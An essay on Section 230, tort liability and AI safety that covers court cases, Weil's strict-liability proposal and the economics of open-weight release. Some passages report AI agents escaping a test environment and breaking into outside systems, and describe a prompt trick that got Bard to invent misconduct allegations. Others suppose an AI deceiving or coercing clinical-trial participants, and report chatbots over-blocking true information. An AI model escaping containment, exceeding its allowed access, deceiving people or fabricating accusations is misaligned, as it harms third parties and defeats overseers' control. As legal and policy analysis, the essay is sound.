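# Section 230 and AI safety: would exposing AI developers to lawsuits make their products safer?

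## What Section 230 covers and what changes without it

Section 230 is a US federal provision (47 U.S.C. 230) that shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress enacted it in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. Someone falsely accused on Facebook can sue the person who wrote the accusation, but usually not Facebook.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT fit this arrangement badly because the company that runs the service also supplies the system that produces the words, so there may be no other author to sue. GZERO Media reports that many legal experts therefore think Section 230 does not cover a chatbot's output, and Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during an oral argument. If they are right, injured people can sue the developer (the company that trained the model) or the deployer (the company that offers it to users in a product), which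 are often the same company.

People disagree about whether exposing AI developers to lawsuits would make their products safer. Some expect the threat of damages to push companies into testing their models and adding safeguards. Others expect it mainly to discourage companies from publishing models openly and to favor large firms with large legal budgets. Both predictions depend on how much Section 230 blocks these lawsuits and how hard they are to win without it.

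### The sentence and the test

Section 230's central sentence bars courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" (roughly, any website, app or other online service) as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider." An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the material.

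Courts draw three requirements for immunity from Section 230(c)(1). The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the harmful information, and someone else must have provided that information. If all three are met, the claim fails even if the defendant was careless.

Judges look at whether liability would rest on publishing, so plaintiffs can't get around the publisher requirement by relabeling the claim. The Congressional Research Service's brief overview (2024) lists defamation, negligence and housing discrimination among the claims judges have dismissed on this basis.

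The words "in whole or in part" matter most for AI because they mean two parties can both be content providers for the same item. A company therefore can't keep its protection just by showing that a user was also involved. The usual reading comes from the 2008 Roommates.com decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, which held that a service loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Fixing the spelling in a libelous post would not count as a material contribution, but adding the libel would.

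### A listing, a summary and an invention

If a web page falsely accuses a woman of fraud and a search engine lists the page with a snippet of its text, Section 230 protects the search engine. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016), a federal appeals court held that Google was not liable for reproducing allegedly defamatory text in this way.

The uncertain case is one in which a model accurately summarizes the page, repeating its accusation in new words. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, citing work by Derek Bambauer, allows that the company may still have immunity.

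Finally, suppose no page accuses the woman of anything, and the model generates the accusation anyway. Volokh thinks immunity is very unlikely in this case, because the company's program supplied what makes the text defamatory. Matt Perault, another scholar of the question, also expects courts to deny immunity. Defenders of immunity answer that a language model assembles its output from patterns in text that other people wrote. Volokh replies that human writers do that too, and that someone who composes a new libel by copying each word from a different web page is still responsible for it. He adds that immunity would leave the woman with nobody to sue, whereas in the usual Section 230 case she can still sue whoever wrote the post.

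AI summaries can easily add claims that their sources don't make. In 2026 a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. According to Techdirt, the summaries had tied two publishers to scams, and the court found that none of the linked sources made those connections. It treated the overview as Google's own content, unlike the list of links below it. The ruling was made under German law and doesn't bind American courts, but an American court hearing such a case would face the same facts.

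### How far American courts have gone

The clearest American ruling so far concerns advertising. In Bouck v. Meta, investors lost money in a pump-and-dump scheme, in which scammers talk up a nearly worthless stock and then sell their own shares. The scammers found these investors through ads on Facebook and Instagram. According to the complaint, Meta's tools helped make the ads, including at least 86 variations featuring a well-known Bank of America analyst. One tool, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to write new text and alter images.

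In March 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. His opinion, excerpted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), relies on an experiment by a Reuters journalist who asked the tool for an ad about making 10% weekly returns. The tool produced the ad and added new lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Seeborg conceded that the tool would not have produced such language without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta."

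Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, three lawyers at the firm Katten, point out that Judge Seeborg didn't need to go this far and could have stopped at finding that Meta plausibly contributed to the ads. A contributor usually faces a claim for aiding and abetting, which requires proof of knowledge or intent. A creator can be liable directly, and some direct claims, such as false advertising under federal law, require no proof of intent. The lawyers also think the reasoning in earlier cases favored Meta, since the tool works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers. That is a fair point about the tool, but it doesn't address who wrote the extra sentences in the ads.

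Two other rulings from the same federal district upheld Section 230 protection. On the day of the Bouck ruling, Seeborg dismissed Suddeth v. Meta, which involved a similar scam. The Suddeth plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads, not that Meta's AI had helped write them. In Ryan v. X Corp. (2024), where a user sued over an account suspension, X had immunity even though, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes, it had allegedly used an AI system to pick the account for suspension. Under these rulings, a company can use AI to sort other people's content without losing protection. Bouck differed because Meta's AI had allegedly written some of the content. But the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, held in Anderson v. TikTok (2024) that TikTok's recommendation algorithm itself fell outside Section 230.

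Bouck is also weaker than the headlines suggested. Seeborg was taking the plaintiffs' allegations as true, and his ruling binds no other judge. In June 2026 he dismissed the case on different grounds, as the law professor Eric Goldman describes in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). The argument that defeated Meta's immunity also led to the dismissal, because if Meta did help write false statements that led people to buy stock, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a 1998 federal statute bars suits of that type under state law. In July another judge of the same court applied the same reasoning to two similar suits.

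None of this settles whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's output. In August 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still called the treatment of generative AI output an issue of first impression, and no chatbot ruling appears to have followed. One reason is that AI companies have avoided raising Section 230 as a defense. OpenAI did not raise it when a radio host, Mark Walters, sued over a false ChatGPT statement about embezzlement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that OpenAI saw no reason to risk a bad precedent in a case it could win on other grounds. Character.AI, which runs a chatbot app, had not raised it either when Fortune (2025) reported on a suit over a teenager's suicide. Bills in Congress would settle the question by statute.

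Even where Section 230 applies, it has become less valuable to AI developers in the Ninth Circuit. Much of its value came from ending cases early, before the expensive stages of litigation. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in California v. Meta that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not a right to avoid being in court. A trial judge can still dismiss a case early, but a company that is denied dismissal under Section 230 can no longer appeal immediately and must first litigate to the end. Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt, argues that the panel got the legislative history wrong and removed the most important part of the law. Sophia Cope of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) about smaller services that lack Meta's money.

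### What a plaintiff still has to prove

A company without immunity is not thereby liable. It has lost one defense, and the plaintiff now has to win an ordinary case.

Most suits against AI companies are tort suits, in which the plaintiff seeks damages for a wrongful harm other than a breach of contract. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. Product liability applies to makers and sellers when a defect in a product's design, manufacture or warnings causes harm. Some product liability claims are strict, meaning the defendant can be liable even if it took reasonable care. Even then, the plaintiff has to prove the defect, and for a faulty design many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative existed, which is close to asking whether the designer was careless.

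In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a type of harm the law compensates. In a product liability case, the plaintiff must show a defect instead of a breach. A claim against an AI company can fail if the plaintiff can't prove any one of these elements.

Duty and causation are hardest to establish when a third person does the harm. In May 2026, the family of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI in federal court (Brown 2026, *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*). The man's widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable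 For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). These arguments do not depend on Section 230.

In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in the Walters case without a trial, partly because it found no breach of the duty of care. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's summary, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI's extensive work to reduce false output showed it had not been negligent. Volokh does not think such disclaimers should be enough to avoid liability.

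The type of damage can also be an obstacle, because California courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss. In March, Judge Seeborg allowed the negligence claim in Bouck despite that rule, but The Volokh Conspiracy questioned his reasoning, citing a 2019 California decision. If that criticism is right, someone who loses only money to a scam that AI helped write will struggle to recover it through a negligence claim.

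Defamation chiefly requires a false statement of fact and some degree of fault. Walters lost his suit, but a similar one has survived a motion to dismiss. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over output from Bard, its earlier chatbot, that allegedly included false accusations of sexual assault. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit. Claims Journal reports that Adams relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. She also let stand Starbuck's theory that Google deliberately built in a bias against him, which Starbuck says he learned from the chatbot. That is weak evidence, because chatbots readily make things up. The ruling only allows Starbuck to gather evidence, whereas Walters lost at a later stage, after the court had reviewed the evidence in his case.

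### The First Amendment defense

With Section 230 in doubt, AI companies have turned to the First Amendment's protection of free speech. That protection would block some claims, but the Congressional Research Service judges that it is likely to be less extensive than Section 230's.

The leading case is Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after becoming obsessed with a Character.AI chatbot. Garcia sued the company and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology. She argued that the chatbot was a defective product. Character.AI answered that the First Amendment barred the claims because they targeted expression.

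In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Conway wrote that the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech (quoted in Brittain, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit*), but declined to decide at that stage whether chatbot output is protected. Conway also treated the app as a product, which made claims of defective design and failure to warn possible.

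Commentators disagree about whether courts should treat chatbot output as protected speech. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that if output has no protection, the government could dictate what chatbots tell people about politics. Volokh noted that great literature also manipulates emotions, and would not want a jury deciding whether *Romeo and Juliet* portrays suicide too kindly. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, replied that a chatbot's output is statistical correlation and communicates no person's thoughts. The law professor Mary Anne Franks argued that even if the output is speech, some speech, such as incitement and threats, has never been protected. Franks's argument looks the most useful to plaintiffs, because it lets a court rule for them without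 placing all chatbot output outside the First Amendment.

The same dispute has arisen in the Florida State University case, where the widow has told the court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### Harms that do not involve publishing

All of these cases concern words or images. AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, can also do damage through their actions. In July 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment through an unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests. In some of the prompts, the models were told that everything around them was simulated, but this was false because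 of a configuration error.

A company that sued over such a break-in would claim that OpenAI or Anthropic failed to contain its agent. Section 230 would not apply, because that claim does not treat the developer as the publisher or speaker of anything. The federal hacking statute, which punishes intentional access, raises harder questions. Techdirt reports a general view that the July incidents probably did not violate it, partly because no human decided to break in. In August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit held that Perplexity's shopping assistant was "a tool, not a person" under that statute, and that the user who sent it was the one gaining access. In the July break-ins, no user had told the agents to attack those companies. Repealing Section 230, or declaring that it never covered AI, would not help a court decide who is responsible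 for the break-ins.

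## The case that liability leads developers to test and add safeguards

A developer that does not pay for the harm its model causes will tend to spend too little on preventing it. Economists call this harm an externality because it falls on people outside the sale. A developer has other reasons to be careful, such as keeping its customers, but they are weakest when the victim is a stranger who never used the product. Awarding damages to the victim makes the developer bear the cost of the harm.

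A hypothetical model has a 5% chance of causing $500 million of harm to other people, and a $9 million safeguard would cut that chance to 1%. The safeguard would reduce the expected harm (the chance multiplied by the size) from $25 million to $5 million, a $20 million reduction. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would buy the safeguard, but one with immunity would skip it because it would get nothing back for the $9 million.

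If victims recover only 40% of their losses, because some never sue and others lose in court, the safeguard saves the developer $8 million. That is less than it costs, so the developer skips it again. In this example, victims have to recover at least 45% before the safeguard pays for itself. A small company with only $200 million to lose would also skip it, even if every victim won in court. A $500 million judgment would cost the company only $200 million, so the safeguard is again worth $8 million to it. Removing immunity therefore helps only if ordinary tort law makes developers pay a large enough share of the harm.

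The advocacy group Public Knowledge opposes any shield for AI developers, whether under Section 230 or a new law. Its *Sorry Sydney* argues that without a broader law on AI, tort suits are one of the only checks on companies that rush models to market. Matt Perault had warned that developers who could be sued would deploy models only where they could bear the potential costs. Public Knowledge agrees and welcomes that result. It grants that large companies can afford lawsuits more easily than small ones, but argues that this is no more reason to shield small developers than to shield small restaurants from food-poisoning suits.

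This argument is partly out of date. Its author wrote it in the early days of Bing's chatbot and called the benefits of language models speculative and ChatGPT mostly "a fun toy." The restaurant comparison holds up better, but restaurants know how to avoid poisoning people, whereas no developer knows how to stop a model from ever giving a harmful answer.

### Which precautions the law rewards

The example assumed that the developer's cheapest way to avoid damages was also a way to make the model safer. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) examines that assumption by considering who could win a lawsuit over the kinds of output that developers' own testers try to provoke. Its test cases are a model that helps with a crime, one that contributes to a death or injury, and one that defames somebody.

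In the first case, a user asks for a manual on becoming a contract killer, follows it and kills someone. In 1997 a federal appeals court let a suit go ahead against the publisher of such a book, but the publisher had admitted that it meant to help criminals, which an AI developer will hardly ever do. Henderson and colleagues think a developer would not be liable for aiding the crime just because it was careless, and probably not even if it was generally aware that its model gives dangerous advice.

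Plaintiffs suing over a death or injury must prove that the AI product caused it, which is especially hard in suicide cases, where defendants can point to the victim's mental state. Courts also hesitate to award damages for inaccurate information. One court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable for presenting a deadly mushroom as edible. If a user went to great lengths to get around the model's safeguards, a court may blame the user rather than the developer.

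The main obstacle in defamation cases is state of mind. A public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A model has no state of mind, and its developer usually knows that the model sometimes makes things up but not that it made up this particular claim, so possibly nobody is liable.

Henderson and colleagues concluded that companies were unlikely to pay damages for most harmful speech by their models. They wrote before the Garcia ruling, which let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed, so their forecast now looks somewhat too favorable to developers.

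Their analysis of design choices has held up better. Section 230 favors a system that only quotes web pages over one that writes its own answers, although quoting isn't always safer. Google's search engine once answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting a website's list of things not to do. A developer might keep its immunity if its system quotes a page encouraging suicide, but might lose it by training its model to steer away from such material.

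Human feedback creates a similar problem. Developers hire people to write and rate answers, then train the model on the results. This generally makes the model safer, but it also makes the company look more like the author of the output, and the records can show that the company knew about a danger. However, the same work can count as reasonable care in a negligence case.

A developer worried about defamation could also train the model to say only nice things about people, which is much easier than making it accurate. But the model would then leave out true and important facts, for example about a sexual predator. A developer worried about negligence might spend its money on warnings. Henderson and colleagues therefore oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability. They would ask whether the developer used standard practices for reducing the risk, whatever its state of mind.

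Even a developer that tests its model and adds safeguards will have failures. Google's Bard declined to answer when asked what Peter Henderson had been accused of. But when the prompt began with "Be a great private investigator," it invented allegations of academic misconduct and included made-up quotations.

### Weil's proposal

The law professor Gabriel Weil accepts the basic argument for liability but thinks developers would pay far too little under current law. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) is mainly about catastrophes, such as an AI system helping terrorists build a biological weapon.

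The first difficulty is that a plaintiff suing for negligence normally has to name a precaution the developer should have taken, and nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says he expects courts to examine how a developer built its model, but not whether it should have released the model at all. He compares this to a car accident, where courts ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians.

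The other difficulty is that a catastrophe may leave nobody able to collect damages, because the developer would go bankrupt or the courts might no longer be working. Insurance doesn't solve this, since Weil estimates that current policies cover at most around $10 billion.

Weil would make developers strictly liable. They would have to pay for harm their systems caused even if they had taken reasonable care, so they would have a reason to look for new precautions instead of just matching what other companies do, and to delay a release if they couldn't find any. Courts could impose strict liability by classifying the training and deployment of unpredictable systems as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a category that already carries it. Weil thinks they should, but doesn't expect them to by default. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway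 AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they see AI as socially useful.

Weil would also have legislatures require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough capital. This requirement would help with developers who underrate the danger, because an insurer would have its own money at stake.

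His most unusual idea is to use punitive damages in small cases to charge for the risk of catastrophes that didn't happen. For example, an AI system running a clinical trial might deceive or coerce people into taking part, and a hundred of them might suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. If the jury also found that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion, so each plaintiff would receive another $20 million.

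That is 200 times each plaintiff's actual loss. American courts resist such high multiples, and they generally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Weil thinks state courts could change the second rule but that legislation is more likely. Even legislation isn't very likely, though. He told AXRP that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue.

The developer can expect to pay the full $2 billion only if a smaller accident is almost certain to come before the catastrophe. If the chance of one is 10%, the developer can expect to pay $200 million for the same $2 billion risk. Weil accepts that his scheme needs a high probability of such near misses, and says that other policies would have to cover catastrophes that come without one.

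Weil's essay does not mention Section 230 and assumes that the injured person can sue. That is probably right for an AI agent that coerces people into a drug trial, but less certain for a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon. Strict liability would not help a plaintiff whose claim Section 230 blocks. But repealing Section 230 would not solve either of the problems Weil raises, because negligence would be just as hard to prove and a bankrupt company would still be unable to pay.

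### Fixing the risk or hiding the signs

A developer that faces $2 billion in damages for a near miss will try hard to avoid near misses. The cheapest way may be to train out the small, visible failures without fixing whatever could cause a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe would then remain, but the public would no longer see the smaller failures that could have alerted them to it.

Weil told AXRP that this worries him. He proposes adjusting punitive damages according to how much preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. If the only way to stop the deception in the clinical trial was to make the system honest in general, damages should be high. If a simple filter on recruitment messages would have been enough, damages should be low, so the developer would gain little by installing the filter just to avoid them.

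This would be hard for a jury, which would have to estimate both the chance of a catastrophe and how much an untried fix would have reduced it. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk relies on such estimates, and that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed. He adds that juries can be imprecise as long as they don't err consistently in one direction. That may be optimistic, since experts' estimates of these probabilities differ by orders of magnitude.

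Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article, that liability can also discourage testing, a problem that Weil's adjustment doesn't solve. Safety tests leave records that plaintiffs can use to show that the company knew about a danger, so a developer may prefer not to test. Makers of toxic substances have had the same incentive, but regulators can order them to test. AI developers face no comparable regime, though California and New York now require the largest ones to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. The problem is also worse for AI because the companies hold so much of the knowledge about its risks.

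The need to prove causation can similarly encourage developers to choose the form of release that is harder to trace, even where it is riskier. If a hacker uses a model that runs on the developer's servers, the logs may help victims show which model it was, but there may be no such logs if the developer has published the model's weights. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would make this worse, because under a negligence rule the developer at least has to worry that a jury will find the riskier release careless.

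### Centerpiece or gap-filler

Weil was answering an earlier article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who wanted tort law mainly to fill gaps until regulation was in place. According to Weil, they argued that tort law can't handle very large harms and adapts too slowly, that overconfident developers might ignore it, and that strict liability could hold back innovation.

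Weil replies that a statute could settle the rules in advance and that compulsory insurance would restrain overconfident developers. He thinks strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can directly subsidize any benefits of AI that its developers can't capture. He also doubts that regulators can write good safety rules for a technology that even the leading companies don't know how to make safe. Liability leaves that problem to the companies, which have most of the expertise.

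The three had also suggested the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a possible model. It caps what nuclear power companies can owe for an accident and makes them insure up to the cap. Weil objects that the cap puts the worst risks on the public, when he wants developers to bear them.

In the 2026 article, Ramakrishnan challenges Weil's account of negligence. Courts can find a company careless for releasing a product at all. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued that they had taken reasonable precautions. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from an especially bad failure, such as a chatbot that encourages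 a user's suicide, without further evidence.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could even weaken the incentive to avoid the worst disasters. Suppose a company worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, while the other is more profitable but carries a 1% chance of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster bankrupts the company, so it may as well choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, a company that chose the safer release might persuade a jury that it acted reasonably. Weil's insurance requirement is a partial answer, because an insurer might charge more for the riskier release. But an insurer can go bankrupt too, and damage on this scale is far beyond what any policy covers today.

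Ramakrishnan and Weil both see limits to tort law. Ramakrishnan wants it to develop alongside regulation, with independent experts checking how developers test their models. Weil accepts that it can't deal with election disinformation, or with the pressure companies feel to hurry when a competitor publishes a powerful model. Ramakrishnan has the stronger case on what courts can do now, because negligence already applies to AI developers and most of Weil's plan needs new legislation.

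### What companies have done so far

Other industries offer some evidence that lawsuits change behavior. Ramakrishnan cites a study that found private suits helped start car recalls, and others that found damage to a company's reputation deterred it more than the financial cost did. Calo told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies toward stronger testing, as it has in computer security. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Ramakrishnan also cites, draw on cybersecurity to argue that liability and insurance have limited power to make AI safe.

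In the Walters case, OpenAI's work to reduce false output helped it win, as supporters of liability would hope. But its warnings to users also helped, and a warning costs almost nothing. Henderson and colleagues had expected such disclaimers to fail in most cases, since many users dismiss them as boilerplate. The ruling doesn't show whether either defense would have been enough alone. A cautious developer will do both, but it can learn little from the ruling about how much safety work it needs.

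Warnings should matter less when the harm isn't a false statement. A warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes is a poor answer to the claim that it encouraged a teenager's suicide. In Raine v. OpenAI, over the death of Adam Raine, the complaint alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week so it could release a model one day before Google released its own. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and had published the results. The parties dispute the testing, so a developer that had done none would be in a much worse position.

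Both OpenAI and Character.AI added protections for minors around the time that families sued them. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI on October 22, 2024. The same day, the company announced stronger content limits for minors, a pop-up directing users to a suicide prevention line, and a reminder after an hour of use. The company can't have built these in a day, so the filing itself didn't cause them, though the company may have expected a suit. On December 12, three days after families in Texas sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers.

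The Raine family sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025. That day, OpenAI published a post admitting that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and promising parental controls, which it launched on September 29. The timing is again consistent with the lawsuit having prompted the changes, but government officials were also pressing the company. The day before the suit, 44 state attorneys general had written to AI companies about child safety. On September 11, the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI, Character.AI and five other companies to provide information about their chatbots' effects on children, and on September 16 the Senate held a hearing on the subject.

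Character.AI made its biggest change last, announcing on October 29, 2025, that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Earlier that month, California had passed a law on companion chatbots that lets injured users sue, and the day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for the change.

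The lawsuits had some effect. Garcia and Adam Raine's father both testified at the Senate hearing, and their complaints supplied much of what reporters and legislators knew about the chatbots. The companies also acted before any court had ordered them to pay damages, which fits Weil's view that the expectation of liability changes behavior. But the dates don't show whether the companies acted out of fear of damages, bad publicity or new laws, or whether the changes made teenagers safer.

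## The case that liability chills open release and favors large companies

A company can also avoid damages by not offering the product. When Character.AI barred teenagers from open-ended conversations, it protected some of them but took away a feature that others had used without harm. Critics of liability expect many more such withdrawals, and they expect startups and freely published models to disappear first.

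Perault (2023) argued in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, when ChatGPT was less than three months old, that operating without immunity would be expensive. Almost any prompt might produce text that somebody could sue over, and a long lawsuit costs money even if the company wins. State laws would add to the cost. Section 230 lets a company run the same search engine in Texas and New York, but without it a developer might have to change its model from state to state or leave some states altogether.

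Perault predicted that developers would respond by building models into fewer products, limiting what the models could do and perhaps admitting only vetted users. They would also block many lawful answers to be sure of blocking the unlawful ones. Google and Microsoft could afford lawyers more easily than startups, so the industry would become more concentrated.

Perault concedes that liability would also push engineers to design models that produce less harmful content, and the immunity he prefers is narrow and temporary. He now heads AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and would benefit if they faced fewer lawsuits. He published the argument before he took that job.

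Differing state laws are a burden for AI developers, but carmakers face the same differences and still sell the same cars in every state. The risk that developers will block too much is more serious, because people sue over harmful answers and almost never over refusals. In December 2024, Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to print certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. The filter stopped the false claim, but it also stopped ChatGPT from saying anything true about Hood or anyone else with his name.

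### Small developers and hostile users

Jess Miers answered Perault in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*, arguing that Section 230 does cover ChatGPT, which she compared to a search engine. At the time she worked for the Chamber of Progress, which *Generative AI, Section 230 and Liability* (Hendrix, 2023) describes as an industry coalition whose partners include Meta, Apple, Google and Amazon.

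Miers's policy argument was mostly about small developers. Many independent programmers were offering products like ChatGPT, and few could have coped with a flood of lawsuits. Users also control the prompts, so someone could coax a chatbot into an unlawful answer and then sue over it. She added that developers without immunity might stop building guardrails.

The worry that liability would discourage guardrails comes from the early internet. Courts in the 1990s held that a service that removed some offensive posts could be liable for the ones it missed, so the safest policy was to remove nothing. Congress passed Section 230 partly to end that incentive. But a chatbot developer can't protect itself by doing nothing, because its model writes the answers with or without guardrails, and a model without them will write more answers that people could sue over.

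Miers is more convincing about hostile users. A man who tricks a chatbot into libeling him will probably lose his lawsuit, since he has to show that the libel reached somebody else, but the company still has to pay a lawyer to defend the case.

By January 2026 Miers had changed her mind about the law. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, she says developers at least partly create what their chatbots write, so Section 230 doesn't cover them. She would still protect a company whose user deliberately got around reasonable safeguards, and she expects that generative AI will eventually need its own immunity. This position is much easier to defend than her earlier one, and it is close to negligence law, under which courts already consider whether safeguards were reasonable. The main thing an immunity could add is faster dismissal of lawsuits.

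Goldman (2024) argues in *Generative AI Is Doomed* that generative AI has no equivalent of Section 230, which gave the early internet one national rule and kept most state legislatures from writing their own. State legislators introduced more than 400 AI bills in the first 38 days of 2024, six times as many as in the same period of 2023. Goldman expects the cost of compliance to leave only a few large companies, if the industry survives at all. He suspects that the large companies are not entirely opposed to this outcome, and he interprets OpenAI's calls for regulation as an attempt to hold back its competitors.

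Most of Goldman's lecture concerns regulation, which can impose costs on every developer, including those whose models never hurt anyone. A lawsuit imposes costs only once somebody files it, and plaintiffs' lawyers look for defendants who can pay. Megan Garcia, for example, sued Google as well as Character.AI. Large companies may therefore attract more lawsuits, even though any one suit would do more damage to a small company.

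### Winning late

A judge can dismiss a lawsuit before the two sides have gathered evidence. If the judge doesn't, the company has to hand over documents, let the other side question its employees and perhaps go through a trial, and it pays for all of this even if it wins.

The economist Viscusi gives the example of G. D. Searle, a drug company that sold an intrauterine contraceptive called the Copper-7. In one year, Searle spent $1.5 million successfully defending four lawsuits over the device. That was about 14% of the Copper-7's annual sales of $11 million, and Searle stopped selling it. The same legal bill would not have threatened a product with a hundred times the sales.

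The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026) makes it more likely that defendants who win under Section 230 will win late in the case. A trial judge had refused to dismiss many of the claims that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behavior in young people. Meta tried to appeal immediately under an exception for rights that a trial would destroy, such as the right of some government officials not to face trial. The Ninth Circuit found that Section 230 provides no such right.

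Section 230 provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under a state law that conflicts with it, and it separately forbids courts to hold anyone liable under such a law. Meta argued that the first part must bar the lawsuit itself, since the second already rules out liability. The judges thought Congress might have repeated itself, or wanted to cover suits that ask for a court order instead of money. They wrote that when Congress wants to spare defendants a trial, it does so explicitly. One antitrust statute, for example, grants a "right not to bear the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial." Congress could put the same words into a law on AI.

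Sophia Cope of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects that the full Ninth Circuit took the opposite view in Roommates.com, where it said Section 230 protects websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles." The Meta panel cited Roommates.com several times without addressing that passage. But as the privacy group EPIC explains, a company that could appeal at every stage could drag out a case and make it more expensive for the people suing.

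The ruling changes less than its critics suggest. The Ninth Circuit had never decided the question before, and the Tenth Circuit had reached the same answer in 2016. A trial judge can still permit an early appeal, although the judge in this litigation had refused Meta's request to appeal an earlier order. For AI developers, the ruling matters most in close cases, such as when a chatbot accurately summarizes somebody else's false accusation. The developer could be right about its immunity and still have to go through a trial before an appeals court agreed.

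### Publishing the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can charge for access, watch for misuse, and change or withdraw the model. Open-weight release means publishing the model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. The developer gives up much of the income and nearly all of the control, and it can't recall the copies. Other people can strip out the safeguards, and if whoever did so is anonymous or has no money, a victim may sue the original developer instead.

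Liability can discourage a developer from releasing a model even when its benefits exceed its harms, because the developer must pay for harm to others but the people who benefit don't have to pay the developer. Suppose a release would be worth $100 million to its users, but the developer would earn only $2 million from it, perhaps through consulting, and expects to pay $5 million in damages. It would lose $3 million, so it withholds the model. If the $5 million covers all the harm, society gives up about $95 million in net benefits. A developer that could charge users 5% of what the model was worth to them would break even.

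Supporters of liability can reply that caution matters most when a decision can't be reversed. The $5 million is an estimate, and a developer that has published the weights can't withdraw them if the estimate proves too low. Suppose the model also has a 2% chance of a hidden ability that criminals would use to cause $10 billion of harm. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it might notice and shut the model off after the first $500 million, which makes the expected harm $10 million. Once the weights are public, it can't stop the rest, so the expected harm is $200 million, twice what the release is worth to users. The developer should at least run the model on its own servers for a while before publishing it.

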